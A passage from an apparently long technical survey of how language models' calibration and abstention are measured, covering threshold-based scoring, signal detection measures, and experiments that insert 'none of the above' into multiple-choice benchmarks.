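Changing the threshold separates the two models that looked identical at 0.75. The next table gives their expected points on the same 100 questions, with a reward of $t$ for each abstention.

| Threshold | Calibrated model: abstentions | Points | Overconfident model: abstentions | Points |
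|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 74 | 0 | 70 |
| 0.75 | 40 | 84 | 40 | 84 |
| 0.95 | 100 | 95 | 40 | 92 |

Each question also has a switching point, the threshold at which the model stops answering it. If a model answers at a threshold of 0.6 and abstains at 0.7, its confidence must lie between those values. A tester could use confidence inferred from these decisions to run an ordinary calibration test, by collecting all the questions with a switching point in that range and checking whether between 60% and 70% of the answers are right.

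The connection with the Brier score is exact. Let $y$ be 1 if the answer would be right and 0 if it would be wrong, and compare the model with someone who knows which it is. If the answer is wrong, that person abstains and earns $t$, so a model that answers loses $t$ by comparison. If the answer is right, that person answers and earns 1, so a model that abstains loses $1-t$. The threshold loss is therefore

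$$\ell_t(p, y) = \begin{cases} t & \text{if } p > t \text{ and } y = 0 \\ 1-t & \text{if } p \le t \text{ and } y = 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Adding this up over all thresholds and doubling it gives the Brier loss for that answer:

$$(y-p)^2 = 2\int_0^1 \ell_t(p,y)\,dt.$$

To see why, suppose the answer is wrong. The model gives it at every threshold below $p$ and loses $t$ each time, so the right-hand side is $2\int_0^p t\,dt = p^2$. If the answer is right, the model abstains at every threshold from $p$ upwards and loses $1-t$ each time, so the right-hand side is $2\int_p^1 (1-t)\,dt = (1-p)^2$.

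Ten thresholds are enough for a numerical check. Suppose a model is 70% confident in an answer that turns out to be wrong, and the tester poses the question with thresholds of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. The model answers at the seven thresholds from 0.05 to 0.65 and each time loses an amount equal to the threshold. These losses add up to 2.45, an average of 0.245 over the ten thresholds. Doubling the average gives 0.49, which is the model's Brier loss, $0.7^2$. At 72% confidence the model would make the same ten decisions, but its Brier loss would be 0.518. With a finite set of thresholds, the tester can tell only which two neighbouring thresholds the confidence lies between.

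In the 100-question example, the expected Brier score is 0.15 for the calibrated model and 0.20 for the overconfident one. The two models behave differently only at thresholds between 0.4 and 0.74, where the overconfident model answers the 40 hard questions, and between 0.9 and 0.99, where it still answers the 60 easy ones. The whole difference in Brier score comes from these two ranges. A test with a threshold of 0.75 falls between them, so it did not detect the overconfidence.

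The Brier score gives every threshold equal weight, and other weightings produce other scores. The logarithmic score weights each threshold by $1/(t(1-t))$, so thresholds near 0 and 1 matter most. Both are proper scoring rules, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually holds. In *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, Schervish (1989) developed a way to compare forecasters that covers every simple choice between two actions and includes all proper scoring rules as special cases. Levinstein explains the idea behind Schervish's theorem in practical terms, treating the value of a degree of belief as an average over the good and bad decisions a person might make by relying on it.

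*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) plots average loss against the threshold in a graph called a Murphy diagram. If one forecaster's curve is never above another's, no proper scoring rule ranks that forecaster worse. The calibrated model in the example beats the overconfident one in this sense, because its expected score is at least as high at every threshold. The curves of two real models may cross, and then which model is better depends on the penalties that matter to the user.

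Chow found a further use for decisions at many thresholds. Suppose a tester slowly raises the threshold from 0 to 1. If a calibrated model stops answering a question when the threshold reaches $t$, its answer had a $1-t$ chance of being wrong. Adding up these chances as the questions drop out gives the error rate the model would have if it answered everything:

$$\text{error rate} = \int_0^1 (1-t)\,dA(t),$$

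where $A(t)$ is the share of questions on which it abstains at threshold $t$. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) restates the result as an integral of the rejection threshold over the rejection rate.

For the calibrated model, 40 questions drop out at 0.4 and 60 at 0.9, which correctly predicts $40 \times 0.6 + 60 \times 0.1 = 30$ errors. For the overconfident model, the questions drop out at 0.74 and 0.99, which predicts $40 \times 0.26 + 60 \times 0.01 = 11$ errors instead of the actual 30. The difference of 19 errors in 100 questions equals the model's calibration error of 0.19, because it is overconfident on both groups of questions. If a model were overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others, the two effects could cancel and the predicted number of errors could look right by accident.

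All of this depends on the model applying every threshold to its confidence. Moon points out that if it does, and if the stated threshold doesn't alter its confidence, it cannot answer more questions as the threshold rises, or decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a higher one. Either behavior would show that the model isn't following the rule. But a model can avoid both and still apply the wrong thresholds. Suppose a model's internal confidence is a perfectly calibrated 0.4 on the 40 hard questions, but it treats a stated threshold of 0.74 as if it were 0.4. It will answer those questions until the stated threshold reaches 0.74, just like a model whose confidence is 0.74.

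Decisions at many thresholds can therefore show that the confidence implied by a model's behaviour is miscalibrated, but not whether the problem lies in its beliefs or in how it turns them into decisions. Separating those requires another measure of confidence, such as token probabilities, and some allowance for noise, since a model may answer a question on one run and decline it on the next. Kumaran and colleagues account for this noise by estimating the confidence at which a model is equally likely to answer and to abstain, and treating that as its implicit threshold.

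### Sensitivity and readiness to abstain

In memory studies, people who may withhold answers give substantially more accurate reports than people who must answer everything, though they generally report less. Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, explain this with two processes. Monitoring is a person's assessment of whether a remembered answer is right, and control is the decision to report or withhold it. Someone with excellent monitoring may still report everything if there is no penalty for errors.

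Signal detection theory gives each part a number. For abstention, let the hit rate $H$ be the share of would-be wrong answers on which the model abstains, and the false-alarm rate $F$ the share of would-be right answers on which it abstains. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[z(H) + z(F)\bigr].$$

Here $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that $z(0.5) = 0$, $z(0.84) \approx 1$ and $z(0.16) \approx -1$. Sensitivity, $d'$, measures how well the abstentions identify the answers that would be wrong. The criterion, $c$, measures how readily the model abstains. It is negative when the model abstains readily and positive when it tends to answer. These formulas assume that the evidence of being wrong follows two normal curves with equal spread, one for wrong answers and one for right ones.

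Suppose three models each face 200 questions, and each would get 100 right and 100 wrong if it had to answer.

| Model | Abstains on would-be wrong answers | Abstains on would-be right answers | Abstention rate | Selective accuracy | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 84 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 67% | 76% | 0.99 | −0.50 |
| Bold | 50 of 100 | 16 of 100 | 33% | 63% | 0.99 | +0.50 |
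| Random | 33 of 100 | 33 of 100 | 33% | 50% | 0 | +0.44 |

The bold and random models abstain at the same rate, but only the bold model identifies its wrong answers better than chance. The cautious model abstains twice as often as the bold one but is no better at identifying its wrong answers, so its higher selective accuracy comes entirely from answering fewer questions.

Neither $d'$ nor $c$ measures calibration. If the cautious and bold models are both perfectly calibrated and the normal curves describe their evidence, a threshold of about 0.62 for the cautious model and 0.38 for the bold one would produce the decisions in the table. If both models inflated their confidence but raised their thresholds to match, their decisions would stay the same, and so would $d'$ and $c$. A criterion of zero is also not always best. If the threshold is 0.75, half the answers are wrong and $d'$ is 1,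 the expected score is highest with a criterion of about −1.1, at which the model abstains on 95% of the wrong answers and 73% of the right ones.

In *No Special K!* (2007), Higham used signal detection to study students answering questions from the SAT, a US college admissions test, under different penalties for errors. Formula scoring assumes that a student either knows an answer or guesses, but this all-or-nothing model did not describe the students' performance adequately. A model with graded evidence and two normal curves of equal spread did better. In *Quantity-Accuracy Profiles or Type-2 Signal Detection Measures?* (2011), Goldsmith compared Higham's approach with his and Koriat's, and described them as similar methods with a common goal.

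Separating the two also helps avoid mistaking caution for self-knowledge. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, warn that response biases can distort a simple correlation between confidence and accuracy. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* explains that psychologists designed $d'$ to be mathematically independent of $c$, so that a person with an extreme bias can still score high on ability.

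Recent work has found the same separation in language models, mostly in decisions about whether to act. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares two models on When2Call, a benchmark that tests whether a model should call a software tool. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini have nearly equal balanced accuracy, at 0.65 and 0.64, but Gemma rarely calls the tool even when it should, and Phi calls it on most examples. Adding a direction to a model's internal activations also changed the criterion. In one Mistral model, this raised the rate of tool calls from 37% to 55% and lowered accuracy by about 3 percentage points. Training four models to imitate copies of themselves altered in this way moved the criterion but did not significantly change sensitivity.

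*AgentAbstain* (2026) applies the formulas to tasks that AI agents should either carry out or decline. Sensitivity ranged from 0.99 for GPT-4o to 2.06 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the models differed in how well they distinguished the two kinds of task, not only in how willing they were to act. Gemini had the highest sensitivity but still leaned towards acting, with a criterion of 0.56. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) uses the same analysis for refusals of unsafe requests.

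In these tests, the benchmark's labels determine when a model should abstain. Measuring self-knowledge instead requires comparing the model's confidence or abstentions with its own right and wrong answers, which psychologists call type-2 signal detection. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) did this for four older open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using the probabilities of the tokens in their answers as confidence. AUROC on trivia questions ranged from 0.76 to 0.85. Models with more informative confidence gained more accuracy from abstaining on low-confidence answers, but overall accuracy did not predict the gain. Free-form answers were difficult to mark. An earlier automated scorer failed to recognize 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, and fixing it changed the ranking of the models. Multiple-choice tests largely avoid this problem because the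 answer is a letter.

Cacioli also found that the two normal curves often had unequal spreads. If $z(H)$ plotted against $z(F)$ is a line with slope $s$, then $z(H) = a + s\,z(F)$ and $d' = a + (s-1)\,z(F)$. With equal spreads, $s$ is 1 and $d'$ stays constant, but these models' slopes ranged from 0.78 to 1.18. A $d'$ calculated from a single abstention rate can therefore change even if only the model's readiness to abstain has changed. Dong and colleagues note that the criterion's value depends on a benchmark's mix of examples and isn't comparable across benchmarks.

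Sensitivity also can't be estimated for a model that never abstains, because $H$ and $F$ are then both zero and $z(0)$ is minus infinity. A standard correction keeps the numbers finite by adding half a case to each count and one to each total. If the model has equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the corrected $d'$ is zero, the same as for random abstention, even if the model's token probabilities perfectly separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

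## Experiments that put "none of the above" into benchmarks

When a benchmark includes "none of the above", the tester knows for which questions that option is correct, and can count how often a model picks it correctly and how often it picks it by mistake. Most published experiments report only accuracy, which depends heavily on how often the option is correct, and this varies between experiments.

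Kadavath and colleagues ran an early test in 2022 on MMLU, a benchmark of about 14,000 four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. They replaced the last option of each question with "none of the above", which was therefore correct only when the original last option had been correct, or about one question in four if the right answers were evenly spread. Accuracy fell sharply in their models, which had between 800 million and 52 billion parameters. Calibration for the last option also became much worse, and even the largest model chose "none of the above" less often than it should have. Including five or twenty worked examples in the prompt did not solve the problem. Yet the largest model was well calibrated, except near the extremes, when it was given a single proposed answer and asked to judge whether it was true or false. It had usable information about individual answers but did not use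 it to choose "none of the above".

In *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested seven models, each only on questions it had answered correctly in every possible order of the options. This was to rule out the possibility that the models failed because they did not know the answers. They then replaced the right answer with "none of the above", making that the correct choice. On the MMLU questions, GPT-4o picked it 60% of the time and LLaMA 3 70B only 23%. They suggest that a model may choose the option that seems least wrong without considering it the only right one.

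### How far accuracy falls

In the largest comparison, Tam and colleagues gave 28 models three versions of MMLU questions: the original, one in which "none of the above" replaced the right answer, and one in which it replaced a randomly chosen wrong answer. The models reasoned in writing before they answered.

| Version | Average of 28 models | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
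| Original | 73.8% | 90.8% | 93.4% | 80.2% |
| "None of the above" replaces the right answer | 35.0% | 65.7% | 59.2% | 20.6% |
| "None of the above" replaces a distractor | 67.4% | 85.2% | 86.2% | 76.0% |

Tam and colleagues describe the fall in the second version as a consistent 30–50%, regardless of model size. In percentage points, the fall is between 30 and 50 for 20 of the 28 models, and the full range is 16 to 60. They consider scores in the third version to be in line with the originals, and the models' ranking barely changes (the correlation is 0.98). But the average score still drops by 6 points, although replacing a distractor should, if anything, make a question easier for a model that knows the answer.

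Scores fell least in mathematics, though the paper's abstract and body give different figures. The abstract gives a fall of 14.6% for mathematical reasoning and 48.1% for business ethics, while the body gives 18% for college mathematics and 66.3% for business ethics.

WiCkeD, the benchmark method by Elhady and colleagues, produces a much smaller fall. Across six benchmarks and 18 open models, average accuracy went from 70.8% to 58.5%. This is mostly because "none of the above" is correct on only a quarter of WiCkeD's altered four-option questions. If Tam and colleagues had mixed their two altered versions in that proportion, the average fall would have been

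$$0.25 \times 38.8 + 0.75 \times 6.4 = 14.5 \text{ points},$$

which is close to the 12 points that Elhady and colleagues found. The models and prompts were different, so the match may be partly luck, but a fall of 12 points on one benchmark and 39 on another need not mean that the models behaved differently.

WiCkeD also changed how the models ranked. Qwen2.5-7B scored 74.7% on the original questions, just behind the much larger Llama-3.1-70B at 76.8%, but trailed it by 12 points on the altered questions.

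*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the right answer to questions from MedQA, a standard medical benchmark, with "None of the other answers". On 68 questions, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 63 right to 57 and o3-mini from 65 to 54. Both are reasoning models, trained to work through problems at length before answering. Four other models lost between 18 and 26 questions each, and the largest drop was Llama-3.3-70B's, from 55 right to 29. (The article's text attributes three of these losses to the wrong models, but the counts in its table are consistent.) With so few questions, the estimates for individual models are rough. The 95% interval for DeepSeek-R1's fall runs from 3 to 19 percentage points.

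| Experiment | Models | How often "none of the above" is correct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadavath and colleagues | 4 sizes, up to 52 billion parameters | When the last option had been right | Large fall in accuracy, worse calibration |
| Wang and colleagues | 7 | Always | 17% to 60% right on MMLU questions each model had mastered (no worked examples) |
| Tam and colleagues | 28 | Always in one version, never in the other | 39-point and 6-point falls |
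| Elhady and colleagues | 18 | One in $N$ of the altered questions, with $N$ options | 12-point fall |
| Bedi and colleagues | 6 | Always | Falls of 9 to 38 points |

If "none of the above" is always correct, a model that picks it every time gets a perfect score. Such a test can show that a model is failing to use the option, but a high score doesn't show good judgement unless the tester also checks questions where the option is wrong.

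### Missing knowledge

A model that doesn't know the answer can't be sure that the answer is missing from the list, so some failures to pick "none of the above" must come from ignorance. A tester can see how many by comparing the failure rate on all questions with the rate on those the model reliably gets right when the answer is listed.

Kim and Jung (2026) made this comparison with newer models in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*. They took ten-option mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and deleted the right answer from each. They told models to answer ABSTAIN if none of the choices was correct, so ABSTAIN meant the same as "none of the above" but was not a listed option. They counted a question as reliably solved if the model answered the original version correctly on all three attempts.

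| Model | Accuracy on the original questions | Picks a wrong option, all questions | Picks a wrong option, reliably solved questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 11.6% | 10.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 20.7% | 19.4% |
| Gemini-3.0-Flash | 96.2% | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.5% | 14.4% | 12.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.3% | 31.0% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1% | 52.2% | 45.5% |

Leaving out the questions a model could not reliably solve makes little difference, so ignorance accounts for only a small part of the failures. Newer models do much better than the ones Wang and colleagues tested, but mathematics is the subject where models have the least trouble with "none of the above". Kim and Jung ran the OpenAI and Google reasoning models at low effort and Claude Sonnet 5 at medium effort, so they may have underestimated what those models can do when they reason for longer.

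Tam and colleagues say a low rate of picking "none of the above" suggests that models lack the "meta-cognitive ability" to evaluate and reject all the options. But a model that can solve a problem three times out of three and then picks a wrong number from the list has no gap in its knowledge to notice. Its failure to reject the options doesn't show whether it can recognise questions it can't answer.

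When Kim and Jung told Gemini-3.0-Flash to abstain if it was unsure, instead of if no choice was correct, the rate of wrong picks on reliably solved questions rose from 9.1% to 32.5%. Uncertainty is a poor cue for abstaining here, because a model can be quite sure of an answer that is not on the list.

### Questions that still have a right answer

Some apparent failures are faults in the questions, like the one about the fetus, where a defensible answer remains after the tester removes the keyed option. Estimates of how many questions have this problem vary widely. Kadavath and colleagues thought the replacement made sense for the vast majority of MMLU questions and did not screen them. Elhady and colleagues classified about 20% of the questions in MMLU and two related benchmarks as asking for the best answer rather than the only correct one. Tam and colleagues used stricter rules and found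 that, on average, 73% of questions were suitable in science and technology subjects and 50% in the social sciences. In the medical experiment, only 68 of 100 questions passed a clinician's check.

The screening itself may be unreliable. Tam and colleagues used GPT-4o to decide which questions were suitable and compared its decisions with human ones on a sample of 200. Their preprint reports 72.4% agreement and a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. Kappa corrects raw agreement, $p_o$, for the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$:

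$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad 1 - \kappa = \frac{1 - p_o}{1 - p_e} \ge 1 - p_o.$$

Kappa can therefore never be higher than raw agreement, so at least one of the two figures is wrong. If the 72.4% is right, the model and the human disagreed on about 55 of the 200 questions, so a fair number of the test's questions could be faulty.

Kim and Jung measured how much faulty questions affect the results. They had ChatGPT and Gemini look for problems, then made the final decisions themselves. They removed 119 of 1,237 mathematics questions, 47 because of errors in the answer key and 72 because another option could be correct. One question asks for the ratio of 15 toucans to 60 parrots. The keyed option is "1:04", evidently a garbled 1:4, but "15:60" is also an option and is the same ratio.

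Removing the faulty questions lowered GPT-5's rate of wrong picks from 17.5% to 11.6%. If nearly all its responses could be scored, wrong picks fell from about 216 to 130, so the faulty tenth of the questions had produced about two-fifths of the apparent failures. The effect was smaller on a set of general MMLU questions, where removing 60 of 400 lowered GPT-5-mini's rate from 52% to 47%. Faulty questions can therefore account for much of a strong model's failure in mathematics, but not for most of the failure elsewhere. An unscreened test, such as the one by Kadavath and colleagues, overstates the problem by an unknown amount.

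### Choosing the least incorrect option

Suppose a tester removes tungsten from the options for the question about element 74, and a model scores how well the remaining elements fit, giving osmium 0.2, tantalum 0.15 and rhenium 0.1. If it picks the best fit, it will pick osmium. To pick "none of the above", it has to detect that 0.2 is low by comparing it with some standard for a correct answer rather than with the other two scores. Ordinary multiple-choice questions never require this, so a model can do well on them just by comparing the options with each other.

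Wang and colleagues support this explanation with several further tests. They took the questions that a model had answered correctly in every option order and turned each option into a true-or-false question. On MMLU, LLaMA 3 70B accepted the right answer 97% of the time but rejected wrong ones only 42% of the time. For GPT-4o, the figures were 95% and 73%. They also let GPT-4o choose several options on questions it had got wrong. When it did so, its selection included the right answer about 90% of the time and its earlier wrong answer about 91% of the time.

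They also report, less persuasively, that models were between 84% and 99% as confident in the most tempting wrong option as in the right one. They calculated confidence in the wrong option only from cases where the model had wrongly accepted it. The result therefore shows that models are about as confident in their mistakes as in their correct judgements, not that they usually find a wrong option nearly as convincing as the right one.

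Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, measured how much models depend on comparing options. In one test, they combined the options from five questions about the same long passage into a single list of 20 and asked the model to match each question with its answer. The extra options should not affect a model that recognises the right answer, but they will make the task harder for a model that relies on ruling out three weak options, because answers to the neighbouring questions are also plausible.

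On these questions, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 95.5% to 92.3%, and Qwen2.5-7B, an older and much smaller model, fell from 70.4% to 46.7%. The length of the list did not cause these falls, because both models scored higher than on the original multiple-choice questions when the wrong options came from unrelated passages. A screening step flagged 7.5% of the questions as possibly having a second valid answer in the long list, which is too few to explain the larger falls. Comparison therefore seems to contribute a lot to the scores of weak models but little to the score of the strongest model tested.

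However, reliance on comparing options does not fully explain which models pick "none of the above". Eltahir and colleagues also removed the right answer from two of every five questions and added "none of these" to the ordinary multiple-choice version. Gemma 3 27B lost 14 points from the longer list and Qwen2.5-7B lost 24, so Qwen depended more on comparison. Yet Gemma picked a wrong option on 55% of the questions with no right answer, while Qwen did so on 38%.

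How often models pick "none of the above" depends on the quality of the distractors. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) tested lists from which every correct choice was missing. Models picked the option in 93% to 100% of lists filled with random choices. They picked it in 79% to 88% of lists that kept the original distractors for HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and in only 7% to 37% of lists about cases at the European Court of Human Rights. The option was the same throughout, so a general inability to use it can't explain the low legal result. That result could also reflect missing knowledge, since a model has to understand a case quite well to rule out every plausible legal claim.

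If models choose by comparing options, their confidence should also stay high when the right answer is removed, because the best remaining option can still be far ahead of the others. Tam and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini's average probability for its chosen letter fell by only 0.03 when "none of the above" became correct. The option has since spread to tests with pictures and video, including the 2025 image benchmark HumbleBench. In *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026), six models that answer questions about videos were nearly as confident after the right answer was removed as before, and gave "none of the above" a probability close to zero, so their confidence was not evidence that they knew the answer.

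### Reluctance to pick the option

A model might also avoid "none of the above" because of its wording, regardless of the other options. The phrasing test by Tam and colleagues gives the clearest evidence on this because it changes only that wording.

| Wording of the correct option | LLaMA 8B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer not found" | 13% | 22% | 38% |
| "No valid options" | 22% | 34% | 41% |
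| "None of the options given is correct" | 26% | 36% | 49% |
| "None of the above" | 32% | 32% | 48% |

LLaMA picked "None of the above" more than twice as often as "Answer not found". The latter could be read as a report that a search failed, so some of the difference may come from its meaning. "No valid options" doesn't have that ambiguity, but LLaMA and GPT-4o-mini also picked it less often than "None of the above". The effect is large enough that a tester who measures self-knowledge by the pick rate would reach different conclusions depending on the wording. But no wording brought any of these models above 50%, so a better phrase would not have solved the problem.

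Worked examples can also change how often a model picks the option. When Wang and colleagues added examples in which "none of the above" was always correct, the share of MMLU questions on which GPT-3.5 picked it rose from 24% to 49%, while LLaMA 2 13B's share fell from 17% to 7%. These results don't show whether the models' judgement improved, because the experiment had no questions where picking the option was a mistake.

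Tam and colleagues did include such questions when they tried to train a model to overcome this weakness. They took questions from the MMLU training set and made three versions of each: the original, one with "none of the above" replacing the right answer, and one with it replacing a distractor. LLaMA 3 8B answered each version eight times, and they kept the versions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. They trained one copy of the model to imitate its right answers and another with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour a good response over a bad one. Direct preference optimisation worked better.

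After preference training, accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when "none of the above" was correct, and fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when it was a distractor. Accuracy on the original questions hardly moved, from 63.2% to 63.6%, so the model had not learned more answers. Imitation had a similar effect in the table of results, raising the first figure to 49.5% and lowering the second to 55.0%. (The text gives 52.3% for the first.)

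Some of this is a greater readiness to pick the option. A simple calculation shows what readiness alone would do in its crudest form. Suppose training made the model switch to "none of the above" on a fixed share $q$ of the questions where it would have chosen something else, without regard to the question. To raise accuracy from 0.285 to 0.577 when the option is correct,

$$q = \frac{0.577 - 0.285}{1 - 0.285} = 0.41.$$

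If the switches were random, the model would also abandon 41% of its right answers when "none of the above" was a distractor, and its accuracy would fall from 0.641 to 0.38. Its actual accuracy on MMLU was 0.547, so the switches there were far from random.

Tam and colleagues also tested the trained model on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and reported that the improvement carried over. The same calculation gives a different result on GPQA.

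| | Before | After preference training | After blind switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, option correct | 28.5% | 57.7% | 57.7% |
| MMLU, option a distractor | 64.1% | 54.7% | 37.9% |
| GPQA, option correct | 18.2% | 38.9% | 38.9% |
| GPQA, option a distractor | 39.0% | 30.0% | 29.1% |

On GPQA, the trained model does almost exactly as well as one that switches blindly to "none of the above". Its average over the two altered versions rises from 28.6% to 34.5%, but only because "none of the above" is correct half the time in that average and the model had rarely picked it before. Even a model that knows none of the answers should pick an option that is correct that often. The trained model could have learned to do so from its training data, where the option was correct in one of the two altered versions of each question (before Tam and colleagues discarded some of them). With one model and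 no repeated runs, the close match may be partly chance, but the result is no evidence that better judgement carried over.

Even on MMLU, non-random switching does not prove that the model became better at telling when the right answer was missing. It may already have had some sense of this and started picking "none of the above" on less evidence. Distinguishing these explanations requires knowing how often the model picked "none of the above" by mistake. Accuracy doesn't show this, because a wrong answer on a distractor question could be any of the three wrong options.

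Suppose the untrained model mistakenly picked "none of the above" on 5% of distractor questions, and new mistakes of this kind caused the whole 9.4-point loss of accuracy. The rate of mistaken picks would then be 14.4% after training. Sensitivity, $d'$, would rise only from 1.08 to 1.26, while the criterion, $c$, would fall from 1.11 to 0.43, so most of the change would be greater readiness to pick the option. If some of the model's other wrong answers also became "none of the above" and the rate reached 25%, sensitivity would fall from 1.08 to 0.87. If the rate instead started at 15% and rose to 24.4%, sensitivity would rise from 0.47 to 0.89, a real improvement. The published accuracies are consistent with all three cases.

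Eltahir and colleagues did report both kinds of error. In their ordinary multiple-choice version, every question listed "none of these" as an option. In the version with one long list, the prompt allowed the model to write "none" but did not list it as an option. Both versions had the same questions and the same missing answers. Readers can calculate sensitivity and criterion for each version from the reported error rates.

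| Model | Version | Says "none" correctly | Says "none" by mistake | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Long list | 83% | 20% | 1.80 | −0.07 |
| | Printed option | 90% | 18% | 2.18 | −0.17 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Long list | 72% | 14% | 1.65 | +0.24 |
| | Printed option | 88% | 27% | 1.79 | −0.28 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Long list | 12% | 3% | 0.78 | +1.55 |
| | Printed option | 56% | 13% | 1.27 | +0.49 |

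For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the change of format mostly affected readiness. The model identified more of the questions with no right answer but also abstained on nearly twice as many that had one. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, readiness and sensitivity both rose, while Gemini 3.8 Flash improved on both kinds of question. The two formats differ in the length of the list as well as the printed option, so the printed option may not explain all of these changes.

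A third version better isolates the effect of printing the option. It used ordinary multiple-choice questions and allowed "none" only in the instructions. Qwen3-8B then picked a wrong option on 97.5% of the questions with no right answer, compared with 45.7% when "none of these" was on the list. The figures for Gemini 3.8 Flash were 12.0% and 10.3%. Qwen3-8B declined far more often when the option was printed, although its knowledge was the same. Eltahir and colleagues conclude that any abstention rate should be reported with the format that produced it. They tested these models with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, so the rates may be different when the models reason more.

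### Pattern matching and calculation

Bedi and colleagues interpret the drops in scores on their medical test as evidence that models rely on pattern matching. They argue that a question requires the same clinical reasoning after its right answer is replaced, so a model that reasons should keep its score. If a model has only learned to associate symptoms with answers, its score should drop when the familiar answer is missing.

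But the score would also fall if a model reasoned well and was reluctant to pick "None of the other answers". The experiment didn't test the option as a wrong answer or with different wording, so it can't distinguish this reluctance from pattern matching. Students also do worse when "none of the above" is correct, and few people would take that as evidence that they were matching patterns.

The pattern a model has learned also matters. Memorising a test question together with its answer, say "Reassurance", should help, because the absence of that word from the list would be a good reason to pick "None of the other answers". A looser association that makes several treatments look plausible for the same symptoms would hurt, but it is hard to distinguish from choosing the least incorrect option. A write-in answer, like the one Pachai proposed for students, would help to distinguish them if the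 model gave it before seeing the list, since a model that writes "Reassurance" and then picks a drug has done the medical reasoning but failed to choose "None of the other answers".

Written reasoning had mixed effects. On the three MMLU-type benchmarks where Elhady and colleagues tested it, scores fell by an average of 5.6 points without it and 5.2 with it, but the effect varied widely between models. With written reasoning, the fall shrank from 5.3 points to 1.7 for the version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to follow instructions, but grew from 6.9 to 14.6 for the base model. Two small models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 lost only 2.0 and 2.5 points. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini also had smaller losses in the medical test. Together, these results suggest that reasoning helps models that have learned to do it well, although these models also differ from the rest in other ways.

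Reasoning should help most when a model can work out an answer before seeing the options. Tam and colleagues think this probably explains the small drops in mathematics, and Kim and Jung's results fit that explanation. On questions that GPT-5-mini reliably solved, it picked a wrong option 12.8% of the time in mathematics but 42.2% of the time on general MMLU questions. Kim and Jung caution that this is not a controlled comparison, because the two sets differ in size, subject and number of options. Still, models appear to use "none of the above" best when they have their own answer to check against the list, whereas one would expect the opposite if picking it were a sign of not knowing.

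## Option preferences and answer-format habits

A model that knows nothing about a question still has to return some letter, and its habits then decide which one. These habits, or option priors, also affect answers when the model does know something. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, describe the probability of a letter as a product of a habit and a belief about the content beside that letter:

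$$P(\text{letter } i) = \frac{1}{Z}\;\text{prior}(i)\times\text{belief}(i),$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The product becomes a sum in logits, the raw scores that a model computes for each token before converting them into probabilities. Adding $b$ to one option's logit multiplies its weight relative to every other option by $e^b$.

Suppose a calibrated model faces 100 four-option questions. It gives its best answer a probability of 0.90 on 40 of them, 0.60 on 30, 0.45 on 20 and 0.30 on 10, so it gets 66 right on average when it has to answer. A tester then adds an "I don't know" option, which has the same weight $w$ on every question, relative to a total weight of 1 for the four original options. The model now gives "I don't know" a probability of $w/(1+w)$, and the probability of its best answer falls from $p$ to $p/(1+w)$. If it returns its most probable letter, it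 abstains whenever $w$ is larger than $p$.

| Shift in the "I don't know" logit | Weight ($w$) | Abstentions | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0 | 66% |
| +0.5 | 0.37 | 10 | 70% |
| +0.8 | 0.50 | 30 | 77% |
| +1.1 | 0.67 | 60 | 90% |
| +1.5 | 1.00 | 100 | None answered |

A shift from +0.5 to +1.1 multiplies the abstentions by six, although the model's beliefs about the answers stay the same. A fixed habit with a weight of 0.67 produces the same decisions as a rule to answer only when more than 67% sure, even if the model never weighs the consequences of answering or abstaining. The abstentions still fall on the questions the model is least sure about, so they give information about its beliefs, but their number may reflect only the habit.

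The same habit has a different effect if the tester samples a letter in proportion to its probability. At a weight of 0.50, the model abstains on a third of the questions of each kind, including those where it is 90% sure, so its abstentions give no information about which answers would be wrong.

### Letters and positions

Models from 2023 strongly favored certain answer letters. Zheng and colleagues gave llama-30B 1,000 MMLU questions with the right answers spread evenly over the four letters, and the model picked A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. Moving every right answer to A raised its MMLU accuracy from 53.1% to 68.2%, and moving them all to D lowered it to 41.2%.

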